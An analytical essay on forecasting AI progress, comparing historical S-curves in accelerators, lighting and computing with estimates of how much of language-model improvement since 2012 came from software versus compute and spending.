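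An open fire produces about 0.002 lumens per watt, a figure that Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* takes from Nordhaus. A tallow candle in 1800 produced about 0.08, hardly better than a Babylonian oil lamp. Gas lamps reached about 0.25 by 1880. Edison's early bulbs gave about 2.6 and tungsten bulbs about 12 by 1920. A compact fluorescent lamp gave 68 in 1992, where the series ends. Good LED lamps now exceed 150.

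Flames and filaments both give off light because they are hot. The soot in a flame is too cool to emit much besides invisible infrared light. A filament can run hotter, but tungsten evaporates quickly even well below its melting point of about 3,400°C. Filament bulbs therefore turned more than 90% of their power into heat and improved very little after 1920.

Fluorescent lamps don't use heat to make light. An electric current makes mercury vapour emit ultraviolet light, which a coating on the glass converts to visible light. More than half the energy is lost in that conversion, because each ultraviolet photon becomes one visible photon with less than half as much energy. An LED produces visible light directly, usually blue, and converts only part of it to other colours. LED efficiency still has a ceiling, because the lumen is defined by the sensitivity of the human eye. Good-quality white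 light can't give much more than about 350 lumens per watt, so the efficiency of the best LEDs can perhaps double once more.

From the candle of 1800 to the fluorescent lamp of 1992, lighting efficiency rose about 900-fold, or 3.6% a year. The price of light in hours of work fell much faster. A worker had to work about 5.4 hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours in 1800 and under half a second in 1992, a 45,000-fold fall, or about 5.7% a year. Better lamps account for a factor of 900 and cheaper energy relative to wages for the remaining factor of 50, so lamps contributed a little over 60% of the fall on a logarithmic scale. These figures include the cost of fuel or electricity but not of the lamp itself, and they follow the best device available. A household that still used filament bulbs in 1992 paid about five times as much for its light.

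Spending plays a different part in lighting than in accelerators. A household that buys a thousand candles gets more light but no more lumens per watt. Money could raise efficiency only indirectly, by paying for research or for a power grid that lets people switch to better lamps. Nordhaus did not measure research spending, so the lighting record can't show whether better lamps became harder to develop.

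The electric bulb also departs from the usual pattern, in which a new method starts out worse than the old one. Edison's bulb gave about ten times as many lumens per watt as the gaslight of the day. But it ran on electricity from power stations that wasted more than nine-tenths of the energy in their coal, and it needed wires that few homes had. Gas lighting therefore survived for decades and became more efficient.

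Official statistics missed most of this progress. Nordhaus calculated that conventional price indexes have overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the early nineteenth century. These indexes track goods such as candles, lamp oil and electricity rather than the light people get from them, so they leave out much of the gain when households switch from one to the next. In this case, the envelope of successive lighting technologies shows progress far better than the history of any one lamp.

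### Computing: a sharp break, then one long stage

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected data on 253 devices. He sets the speed of a person working by hand at one unit, defined as adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying them in 80 seconds. He divides the history into seven stages: manual arithmetic, mechanical calculators, electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and, from 1971, microprocessors. The last five roughly correspond to Kurzweil's five generations.

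Physical limits held back each kind of hardware. Mechanical calculators could work only as fast as their wheels turned and a clerk's fingers moved. A relay has to swing a metal arm to make a contact, which takes around a thousandth of a second. Vacuum tubes have no moving parts and switch far faster, but each needs a hot filament, so large machines used a great deal of power and often broke down. Transistors run cool and last for years, but workers had to wire thousands of them together until engineers learned to print whole circuits on a chip. Chips improved as their transistors shrank, and for decades a smaller transistor also used less power. That largely stopped in the mid-2000s, and heat has since kept most processors to a few billion cycles a second.

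Computing power began growing much faster around 1944, the year that best fits the break in the trend, although the data are also consistent with nearby years. Before that, in a test published in 1909, a clerk using a Burroughs adding machine finished a column of figures in a sixth of the usual time. Nordhaus estimates that calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. From 1850 to 2006 computing power rose about two trillion-fold, and nearly all of that increase came after 1944.

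Nordhaus also estimated how fast the cost of computing fell in each decade. His figures are logarithmic rates, which convert to the following yearly growth in computing per dollar.

| Period | Main hardware | Computing per dollar, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | Vacuum tubes | 57% |
| 1955–65 | Vacuum tubes, then transistors | 53% |
| 1965–75 | Transistors, first microprocessors | 44% |
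| 1975–85 | Microprocessors replacing transistors | 24% |
| 1985–95 | Microprocessors | 110% |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 84% |

Computing growth was slowest while microprocessors were replacing older technology and fastest when they had no competitor. Nordhaus could not explain the earlier slowdown, but he noted that the large gains in the last three decades of his data came from one underlying technology, which combined a 1946 stored-program design with chips descended from Intel's first microprocessor.

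The history of computing only partly supports Kurzweil's account of accelerating returns. The change from calculators to electronics around 1944 fits it, because a new kind of hardware started a faster trend. But the next great acceleration, in the mid-1980s, came without a new kind of hardware. Kurzweil could answer that shrinking transistors took hundreds of inventions, but this again raises the problem of deciding which changes count as new methods.

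Spending more can raise the speed of the largest machine, but as with lamps, it cannot raise a buyer's computing per dollar. Between 1993 and 2006, the world's fastest supercomputer improved by 87% a year, faster than the ordinary computers in Nordhaus's sample. One IBM supercomputer cost about 34 times as much per operation as a personal computer, a premium its owners paid to have that much power in one system.

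Spending on research kept the long-run trend going. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of effective researchers multiplied by their productivity. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen about 18-fold. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline at 6.8% a year. At today's level of difficulty, a research force of the early-1970s size would need about 36 years to double chip density once.

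Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the yardstick used for research productivity. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so the next doubling would add 32 million times the original density, whereas the first doubling added only the original density. Needing many more people for a step that size does not obviously mean that researchers have become less productive. The objection matters for economic theory but makes little difference to a forecaster, because keeping Moore's law exponential has taken a fast-growing research effort, however productivity is measured.

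In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly once they allowed for new types of chip and cloud computing, but that the fall had slowed since the mid-2010s.

### Which case is closest to AI?

| | Accelerators | Lighting | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Electrostatic machine, cyclotron, synchrotron, collider | Flame, filament, fluorescent tube, LED | Calculator, relay, vacuum tube, transistor, microprocessor |
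| Spending | Cost of the record machine rose about a millionfold and bought roughly half the gain | Cannot raise lumens per watt directly | Buys a faster machine, but not more computing per dollar |
| Research effort | Grew from small teams to laboratories with thousands of staff | Nordhaus did not measure it | More than 18 times as many researchers per doubling as in the early 1970s |
| How the curve ended | Slowed after about 1990, when the next machine cost too much | Nearing a limit set by the human eye | Still rising, but more slowly since the mid-2010s |

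AI's inputs most resemble those of accelerators. In both cases the largest machine sets the record, and a bigger budget buys a higher one. Spending's share of growth is also similar. If developers' spending on the largest training runs adds two doublings of effective compute a year, price-performance adds a third of a doubling, and better software adds about 1.3 (as the 22,000-fold estimate for 2012–2023 implies), then spending accounts for about 55% of the growth. Palmer and Gallardo put its share for accelerators at 50%. The software estimate is uncertain, so the match may be partly luck.

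The cost of the largest AI training runs is rising much faster than the cost of particle accelerators did. Accelerator costs rose a millionfold over about 75 years, or 20% a year. Training costs, growing about fourfold a year, would rise as much in ten years. If affordability ends AI's curve, as it slowed the curve for accelerators, that will happen much sooner after the start.

AI companies can afford to spend more than CERN because they sell what they build. CERN relies on government funding, and a new collider brings those governments no revenue. Customers may pay for a larger training run if it produces a more useful model, so the limit on AI budgets depends on how much revenue the models can bring in.

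Spending also has increasing returns in accelerators but diminishing returns in AI. In Shiltsev's formula, doubling the budget for magnets quadruples the energy. In the scaling law, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of a model's excess error. Accelerator progress slowed despite the better returns, which is a warning for AI, though small reductions in error can bring large gains in useful ability.

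New methods can also spread much faster in AI than in accelerator physics. *Ultimate Colliders* gives 5–11 years as the usual time to build a large accelerator, and the ring and magnets suit only one kind of machine. A data centre can switch to a new training method as soon as someone writes the software, so AI has an overhang of existing hardware ready for new methods, which accelerator physicists never had.

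Accelerator physicists had an advantage over AI developers because they could calculate where an electrostatic machine or a cyclotron would stop working and knew what problem its successor had to solve. Nobody has derived a comparable limit for the Transformer.

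## Do technologies usually follow stacked S-curves?

Writers on innovation often cite particle accelerators, lamps and computers because these technologies kept improving for so long. Their histories show that one method can follow another for decades, but not how often that happens. To find out, researchers need a list of technologies that weren't chosen for their impressive growth.

### Tests on many technologies

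Marketing scholars Sood and Tellis (2004) gathered performance records for 23 technologies, from lamps to painkillers, in *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution*. Their 2005 journal article focuses on 14 of them, used in computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer.

In the textbook account, a new technology performs worse than the old one at first, overtakes it once and ends up better. Sood and Tellis thought much of the support for this was circular, because people often identify a new technology by its new S-curve. So they classified technologies by scientific principle. Inkjet and laser printers count as different technologies because one sprays ink and the other fuses powder, regardless of which prints better.

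Most of the technologies did not follow a single S-curve. Performance stayed flat for years and then jumped, and the biggest jumps tended to come after long flat periods. The lead changed more than once between some rival technologies and never changed between others. LCD screens, for example, passed the older cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and took the lead for good in 2001.

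*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. The model estimates the size of each technology's typical improvement, or step, and the typical wait before the next one, using its own history and those of the other technologies. Dividing the step by the wait gives the long-run growth rate. LEDs improved by about 40% every 3.6 years, or 10% a year, while filament bulbs improved by about 12% every 20 years.

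They tested the model on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting and car batteries, with 804 yearly observations. They hid the last five years of each record, fitted several models to the rest, and compared the forecasts with what happened. The errors below are medians, converted from logarithmic units into the factor by which a forecast typically missed.

| Forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|
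| Exponential growth, as in Moore's law | 1.57× |
| Logistic S-curve | 1.31× |
| No improvement at all | 1.27× |
| Step And Wait | 1.22× |

Assuming no improvement gave slightly better forecasts than fitting an S-curve. Adding facts such as the year of introduction and the number of rival technologies reduced the error of Step And Wait to 1.14× but did not improve the S-curve's forecasts. With those facts included, the S-curve gave the best forecast for 5 of the 25 technologies, and the exponential for one.

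This is strong evidence against using a smooth S-curve to forecast a single technology a few years ahead, but weaker evidence about whether technologies saturate. The team counted only products on sale and recorded no change until a better one came out, so the data omit laboratory progress between products and make the steps look sharper than they were. All the forecasts also covered roughly the same five years. They were for individual technologies, so the exponential's poor score is not evidence against extending an envelope across successive technologies.

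Technologies that arrived later improved faster, with a correlation above 0.6 between growth rate and calendar year, which supports Kurzweil's idea of accelerating returns. But most of the older technologies in the sample are lamps and batteries, and most of the newer ones are electronic, so part of the effect may come from the choice of markets. The study also had no data on research budgets, so it cannot show whether the jumps came from new ideas or from more money.

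### A ceiling that kept moving

Optical lithography, the process that prints circuit patterns on silicon chips, is the best-documented case of experts expecting a technology to reach its limit sooner than it did. Lithography machines shine light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) draws on interviews with more than a hundred people in the industry to explain why the predicted limit kept changing.

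The smallest feature a machine can print is roughly

smallest feature = k × wavelength / NA,

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the optics and the resist. In the late 1970s experts thought k was about 1 and that wavelengths below about 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) would be impractical.

Larger lenses seemed ruled out because they reduce the depth of focus, the distance the wafer can be out of position before the image blurs. Depth of focus is 0.5 × wavelength / NA², which equals the smallest feature multiplied by 0.5/NA when k is 1. Chipmakers wanted it to be at least three times the smallest feature, which limited NA to 0.167. At a wavelength of 0.24 microns, the smallest possible feature was therefore 0.24/0.167, or 1.44 microns. Experts expected X-rays or electron beams to replace light during the 1980s.

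The wavelength in the table below is 0.24 microns throughout.

| Change | NA | k | Smallest feature (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions of the late 1970s | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Larger lenses built in the 1980s | 0.43 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Chipmakers accept a depth of focus equal to the smallest feature | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Better resists and process control, in research settings | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

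The formula was correct, but experts had calculated the limit using the lenses, resists and working habits of their own day. The limit moved when Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies, entered the industry and made much better lenses, and chipmakers learned to work with less margin for error.

By 1994 the industry put the limit at about 0.2 microns and expected a replacement within three or four years, but that forecast also failed. Chipmakers moved to shorter wavelengths, put water between the lens and the wafer, and eventually printed features of about 0.04 microns in a single exposure. Extreme ultraviolet machines, which use a far shorter wavelength, were not used in mass production until around 2019.

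The old method's progress also delayed its rivals. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. Engineers had designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 a machine needed to reach about 0.1 microns to be worth buying.

Clayton Christensen, whose case studies helped popularise S-curves, found a similar problem in disk drives. In articles published in 1992, he compared companies that used the same kind of recording head, the part that writes data to the disk. Some got far more out of the old design than others, so the curve flattened at different points for different companies. He suggested that expecting a technology to stall could cause it to stall, because companies that expected this moved their engineers elsewhere.

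The plateaus in Foster's charts of performance against effort may therefore have occurred either because the technology was near its limit or because the best people had stopped working on it.

### When no successor arrives

The replacement model assumes that devices arrive on schedule, but a theory of stacked S-curves does not specify how long the flat stretches between curves last.

The air speed record is a clear example of stacked S-curves. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, in Astral Codex Ten, describes three or four generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets, each of which improved until it reached its limits. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since an American plane, the SR-71, set it in 1976. The rocket-powered X-15 had already flown at more than 7,000 km/h in 1967, but it had to be dropped from a bomber and never became a practical aircraft. A faster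 plane was technically possible, but, much as with the next large particle collider, nobody had enough reason to pay for it.

AI Impacts lists other trends that stopped. Its 11 data series contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted an average of 20 years, and 18 plateaus, which lasted an average of 21 years.

| Record | Plateau began | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Highest crewed flight | 1970 | 53 years, and continuing in 2023 |
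| Tallest structure | 1963 | 46 years |
| Longest bridge span | 1937 | 45 years |
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1940 | 30 years, to the end of the data |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 1988 | 27 years |
| Capacity of fibre-optic cables | 1985 | 5 years |

The plateaus had different causes. Some designs came close to a physical limit, falling fuel prices reduced the reward for efficient tractors, and several plateaus began around the Second World War, when researchers had other priorities. Some were still going when the data ended, so the true average plateau length is more than 21 years.

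The list was compiled to illustrate progress stopping, and Heninger identified the plateaus by eye. It therefore shows that long plateaus happen, but not how common they are. A random sample of technologies would probably include more steady trends than this list does, but fewer than the textbooks do.

### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that survived some selection. Suppose a successor arrives on time at half of all handovers, purely by luck. Of 160 technologies, about ten will get through four handovers in a row. Those ten have long, straight charts, and they are the ones people write about. Anyone who studies only these ten will conclude that successors always arrive, although each technology has just an even chance at its next handover.

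The bias matters less if technologies differ in lasting ways. Suppose half of them have a 90% chance of getting through each handover, because demand is strong and physical limits are far away, and the other half have a 10% chance. Almost every technology that gets through four handovers is then from the first group, so its chance at the fifth is close to 90%. How much we can trust a long record therefore depends on what produced it and whether those conditions will last. Particle accelerators had decades of successful handovers until governments would no longer pay for the next machine.

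Alexander suggests using Lindy's law when we do not know what drives a trend. The law holds that, on average, a process will last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted a years has an a/(a + x) chance of continuing for at least x more. If AI scaling began in 2019 and has lasted seven years, it has a 50% chance of continuing for at least another seven and a 22% (2/9) chance of ending within two.

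Dating the trend from AlexNet in 2012 instead cuts that 22% to about 12%, so the answer depends on the starting point, which the rule does not specify. The rule also assumes that the observer sees the trend at a random point in its lifetime. But people ask how long AI progress will last because it is unusually fast, which may make a slowdown more likely than the rule implies.

### Why the joins are often smooth

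Long-run charts can look smooth even when the devices behind them have nothing in common. Buyers rarely switch to something that does the same job worse, so, as in the replacement model, a new device takes over only when it performs as well as the old one. The slope always gets steeper at that point, because the new device must be improving faster to catch up.

Improvements to the old technology in response to the new one can smooth the curve further. Henderson cites research on iceboxes and steam locomotives, both of which improved dramatically once they faced competition from electric refrigerators and diesel engines.

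The explanation fails when a device is already far ahead by the time anyone can measure it. According to AI Impacts, lasers raised the maximum intensity of artificial light about ten billion-fold in 16 years, and the record then did not change for 19 years. In the study by Sood and colleagues, the average step in fibre optics was about ninefold.

Buyers also don't always wait for a new technology to match the old one before switching. In Christensen's history, the 8-inch disk drives of around 1980 held much less than the 14-inch drives in mainframe computers, but they suited smaller machines. Their capacity grew faster than mainframe users' needs, and within several years they were good enough for many of those users, who switched even though the larger drives still held more. A chart of the highest capacity available would not show this change.

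### What this means for AI

Early data are a poor basis for predicting AI's limit. A logistic curve fitted to early data is unstable, as the first section explained, and lithography shows that even a correct physical formula can give the wrong limit if its inputs can improve. A limit predicted from the scaling law could be wrong for the same reason, because better designs and training texts may change the law's exponent and floor. But trends in other technologies have stopped, so it isn't safe to assume that AI's next method will arrive in time or that someone will pay to develop it.

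To test whether AI methods form stacked S-curves, researchers would have to choose a list of methods before looking at the results and include those that failed. They would need each method's best result in each year, at several fixed training budgets, on a measure without a maximum score. If the methods do form stacked S-curves, an old method's gains at a fixed budget should shrink until a new one overtakes it. If spending matters most, performance at a fixed budget should change little over time, whichever method is used. If the important methods depend on scale, a new method's lead should be small at low budgets and grow as budgets rise.

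The records would have to continue after a new method takes over and include the research effort behind each method. Otherwise, a method that has reached its limit looks the same as one that its developers have abandoned. LSTMs, for example, had not reached a limit in Gundlach and colleagues' small runs, but language researchers largely stopped working on them once the Transformer took over.

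## How much of the gain since 2012 came from better software?

Several researchers have tried to measure how AI's gains divide between methods and money, because the histories of other technologies can't show this. They estimate the yearly rate of software progress and compare it with the growth of compute. Their central estimates of software progress run from about 2× to 60× a year. The lowest estimates imply that most of AI's progress came from bigger budgets and cheaper chips, and the highest imply that most came from software.

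### Two ways to estimate software progress

One way to measure software progress is to fit a line through models of equal capability. A researcher picks a score, finds the first model that reached it, and then looks for later models that reached it with less training compute. If, hypothetically, one laboratory needed 10^25 FLOP to reach that score and another needed 10^24 a year later, software progress was 10× that year.

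This method requires few assumptions, but most developers don't publish their training compute, so a trend line often has only a handful of points. One odd pair of models can then produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, used around a fifth of the training compute and performed about as well. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 244 million-fold in a year.

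The other way is to fit one formula that links capability to both compute and release date for all the models at once. Any improvement that goes with a later date, after allowing for compute, counts as software progress. This uses far more of the data, but the estimate is reliable only if the formula is right. Newer models have usually had both more compute and better software, so the two effects are hard to separate.

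### The starting point: about 3× a year

The best-known estimate uses the statistical method. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, a standard set of mostly newspaper text. They began with DeepMind's formula for loss, in which error falls as parameters (N) and training tokens (D) increase. They then let better software stretch both quantities over time:

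L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the model's publication date in years, and a and b are the rates at which better software increases the effective number of parameters and amount of data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so software multiplies effective compute by e^(a + b) each year. The team left out the floor in DeepMind's formula because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that did well at predicting the performance of models left out of the fit.

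Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. Their data begin in 2012, but the often-quoted total of 22,000× covers 2014 to 2023, because 2014 is the date of the earliest model whose compute they knew. That total comes from compounding the trend over nine years, and they caution that they saw no gain even as large as 10,000× between any actual models.

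Compute rose about a millionfold over the same nine years. That is 20 doublings, compared with 14 for software, so software accounted for about 42% of the growth in effective compute.

The team also estimated how much each input had reduced prediction error. By this measure, software contributed less. The answer depends on the order in which one adds the inputs, so they averaged over every possible order, a game-theory technique called the Shapley value. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, larger models account for 49% of the improvement, more training text for 32% and better software for 19%. Between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3, software accounts for only 7%. Across all the comparisons, its share ranged from 5% to 40%.

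The statistical method also attributes much less of the gain to the Transformer. Ho and colleagues estimate its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2× (interval 3.3× to 46×), or about a fifth of all the software doublings. In the retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer accounted for 72%. The formula assumes that the Transformer cuts the error by the same proportion at every scale, and the estimated gain is nearly the same at 10^22 FLOP as at 10^25, whereas in the experiments it grew with compute.

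Estimates for other kinds of AI are similar. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, an image recognition test, halved every nine months. The paper pools four measures, and its pooled estimate from retraining experiments is much lower than the others.

### Whitfill's objection

The formula assigns every laboratory the same software quality in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that laboratories differ, and that they choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in small tests. This can bias the estimate in either direction.

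If the laboratories with the best software also train on the most text, their models do well for both reasons, but the formula attributes all of the extra performance to the text. It therefore overestimates the effect of data, which leaves less improvement to attribute to the passing of time, and so it underestimates software progress.

Suppose a laboratory with excellent algorithms can lead the market with a modest training run, while a weaker rival tries to compensate with a huge one. Data then looks less useful than it is, and the estimate comes out too high.

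Whitfill simulated positive and negative correlations between software quality and dataset size, using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. When the true rate of progress was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. The exact figures depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ, and Whitfill warns against taking them too seriously.

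The exponent β suggests the direction of the bias. DeepMind's experiments, which varied the amount of training text while keeping the algorithms fixed, implied a β of about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The rate of software progress is the measured effect of time divided by β, so if their β is nine times too small, their rate is too high by the same factor on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of 3× a year would shrink to about 1.13×, or 13% a year.

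Whitfill describes this as a first-pass argument, and one reason to doubt it is that DeepMind's formula includes a floor and Ho and colleagues' doesn't, so the exponents are not directly comparable. Some of the ninefold gap therefore probably has nothing to do with how laboratories choose their budgets. Leaving out the floor shrinks the measured effects of time and data by about the same proportion, so the ratio between them should barely change. Ho and colleagues report that including a floor made little difference to their doubling time.

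There is better evidence that developers differ. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates improvements that all developers share from those specific to particular developers. Compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, and shared improvements made each unit of compute 7.5 times as effective. But developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed to reach the same capability.

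On a logarithmic scale, shared software accounts for 19% of the combined gain from shared software and compute. Adding the full 61× to the software side raises its share to 42%. That is an upper limit because the 61× is the gap between the least and most efficient developers. Part of the disagreement over software's share is therefore about whether to count a company's private know-how.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

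Loss on Wikipedia text is a poor measure of what recent models can do, so later estimates use benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and the quality of its software, b:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Estimating k, the gain from extra compute, requires models of different sizes that share the same algorithms and data. Only three such families were available, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each. Their average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, capability (b) rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that rise through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×, as much compute each year, so software progress was about 6× a year.

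The range was 1× to 50×, mainly because k is in the exponent. LLaMA 2 has a k of 0.20, which gives 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives 20×. The team had no good explanation for the difference. They also tried other methods with the same index:

| Method | Software progress per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the three LLaMA families | 6× | 1–50× |
| k from all models with known compute | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
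| One regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Lines through models of equal capability | 10× (median) | 2–400× |

The estimate in the second row is probably too low. When k is based on models from many different dates, some of the benefit of better software looks like a benefit of more compute, which raises k and lowers the estimate.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, used only the line-fitting method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher fitted a line at each level of capability for models released between 2023 and 2025, using scores from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The median rate was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. The average is far higher because it includes extreme results, such as one level where the line implied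 30,000× a year. Scher forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Scher measured how quickly developers can match a level of capability that someone has already reached. Followers can train on the leader's outputs, so catching up may be much faster than advancing the frontier. Scher's figure is useful for predicting how fast a capability will spread, but it probably overstates how much software has contributed to the best models.

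Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and 2025 estimates, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. The uncertainty ranges in the studies he collected ran from about 1.1× to 300× a year. With updated data, the interval around his own 2024 estimate widened to 1.5–64×. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thinks it unlikely that the different methods would all point to gains of several times a year by chance. His best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

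That guess includes gains from the later stages of training, which the 2024 study left out. For a simpler check, Ho compares gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with GPT-3. Both used about the same compute in their main stage of training, but gpt-oss-20b did much better on the knowledge test MMLU, which implies software progress of 2–5× a year.

### From rates to shares

Growth rates multiply, so we have to compare their logarithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the training compute of the largest models at about 5× a year, which is 2.32 doublings. Software progress of 3× a year adds 1.58 doublings. Software's share of the growth in effective compute is then

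1.58 / (2.32 + 1.58) = 41%.

The next table keeps compute growth at 5× a year and changes only the software rate.

| Software progress per year | Source of the figure | Doublings per year | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13× | Whitfill's first-pass correction | 0.18 | 7% |
| 1.8× | Low end of the 2024 interval | 0.84 | 27% |
| 3× | The 2024 estimate, rounded | 1.58 | 41% |
| 6.3× | High end of the 2024 interval | 2.67 | 53% |
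| 10× | Anson Ho's best guess in 2026 | 3.32 | 59% |
| 50× | High end of his interval | 5.64 | 71% |

Software contributed more than compute if it improved by more than 5× a year, and most of the published intervals include that figure. So we can't tell from the evidence which contributed more. But software's share of the gain is less uncertain than its yearly rate. Across Ho's 80% interval, the rate varies 25-fold, while the share varies only from 30% to 71%. Unless something like Whitfill's ninefold correction is right, neither software nor compute is negligible.

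Growth in compute also has two sources, higher spending and cheaper computing. If spending adds two doublings a year and better price-performance adds a third of a doubling, then with software improving 3× a year, spending accounts for 51% of the total growth, cheaper computing for 9% and software for 41% (the shares sum to 101% because of rounding). With software improving 10× a year, the shares are 35%, 6% and 59%.

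These rates let us extend the 2024 study to the present. If software improved 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023 and then 3× a year for three more years, while compute grew a millionfold and then 5× a year, software's share of the gain over the whole period is 42%. If software improved 10× a year after 2023, its share is 48%. Two forecasters quoted in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gave a similar estimate, putting software at about half of progress, or roughly 4.5× a year.

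The calculation is less precise than it looks because Ho's 10× includes later stages of training, while published compute figures mostly cover the main stage.

### What the software term contains

A 10× yearly gain in software efficiency is hard to reconcile with how models have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so at that rate software would have become about a million times more efficient between them. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture-of-experts design and newer forms of attention, but Ho doubts that changes like these could add up to a millionfold gain.

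Better training data is one likely explanation. Researchers who measure software progress usually call it algorithmic progress, but the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of it comes from data. Developers once trained models on almost uncurated web text. They now filter that text heavily and add text written by paid experts or generated by other models. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better data from that of better use of the same data, and Ho now thinks data accounts for most of the gains.

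The new data may also help explain why estimates from benchmarks tend to be higher than the 2024 estimate. Developers choose much of it to improve performance on tasks such as coding and mathematics. Such data can greatly raise benchmark scores without making a model much better at predicting Wikipedia articles, so a study that measures prediction loss would miss most of the benefit.

If Millidge is right, the software term reflects a good deal of spending. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. None of this money pays for training compute, so any gains it produces count as software progress in the identity for effective compute.

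Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can also make the gain from software look larger than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT with 3% of its training compute. Counting only that 3% suggests a large software gain, but BERT had to be trained first, so the two models together used 103% of the original compute. Distillation by itself reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, not to reach a new one.

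Leaving out distilled models changed the 2025 study's central estimate only slightly, from about 5× to about 6×. This is a weak test because companies rarely disclose which models they distilled. For example, Ho thinks that OpenAI's o3, a leading model at its release, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

Developers could also have raised benchmark scores by training for the tests. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared models' performance on benchmarks that the big laboratories report with their performance on benchmarks that the laboratories don't. Models did slightly better on the reported benchmarks, by the equivalent of less than three months of normal progress, and the difference could easily have been chance. Deliberate tuning to popular tests therefore seems to explain little of the measured gain.

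Engineers also make better use of their hardware, for example by spreading a training run over more chips without delays. Studies that count FLOP leave out most of these gains because the number of operations doesn't fall, but estimates based on cost include them. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes gives the example of a company that buys chips that are faster at low-precision arithmetic. Its engineers adapt the training method to the chips, and the cost falls by a factor of 1.3. The company could reasonably call this an improvement in algorithms, while an outsider would attribute it to the new chips.

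Byrnes argues that such tuning cannot keep producing exponential gains, because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its theoretical speed and a number can't take up less than one bit. Tuning can still give a one-time gain of perhaps 20× over a careless first version, by his estimate, but engineers have to repeat much of the work whenever the chips or the model change.

### A factor of ten, or of thousands?

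Three well-known estimates of software progress seem to agree on a rate of about 3× or 4× a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute required for training halves every eight months. Amodei's estimate of 4× a year means halving every six months. A study of the price of running models, which removed the effect of cheaper hardware, found a gain of 3× a year, or halving about every seven and a half months. Byrnes thinks this agreement is a coincidence, because each figure measures something different. He thinks the last figure is correct but mostly reflects distillation of large models into small ones.

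Byrnes's own total for the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself, is far smaller. He credits mixture-of-experts designs with 2–3×, and five smaller changes, including newer position encoding and activation functions, with less than 1.5× together. He guesses that improvements Gundlach and colleagues left out gave another 2×. The product is 6–9×, which he rounds up to "probably <10×", or about 30% a year.

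Seven years at 4× a year would give a total gain of about 16,000×. Byrnes accepts that the rate may have been lower in the past, but he thinks Amodei's statement still implies a total of at least 3,000×. Amodei includes better ways of running a model on its hardware, and may include better data, but Byrnes puts both in separate categories. He also separates out inventions that let models handle much longer texts, and doesn't try to estimate their value.

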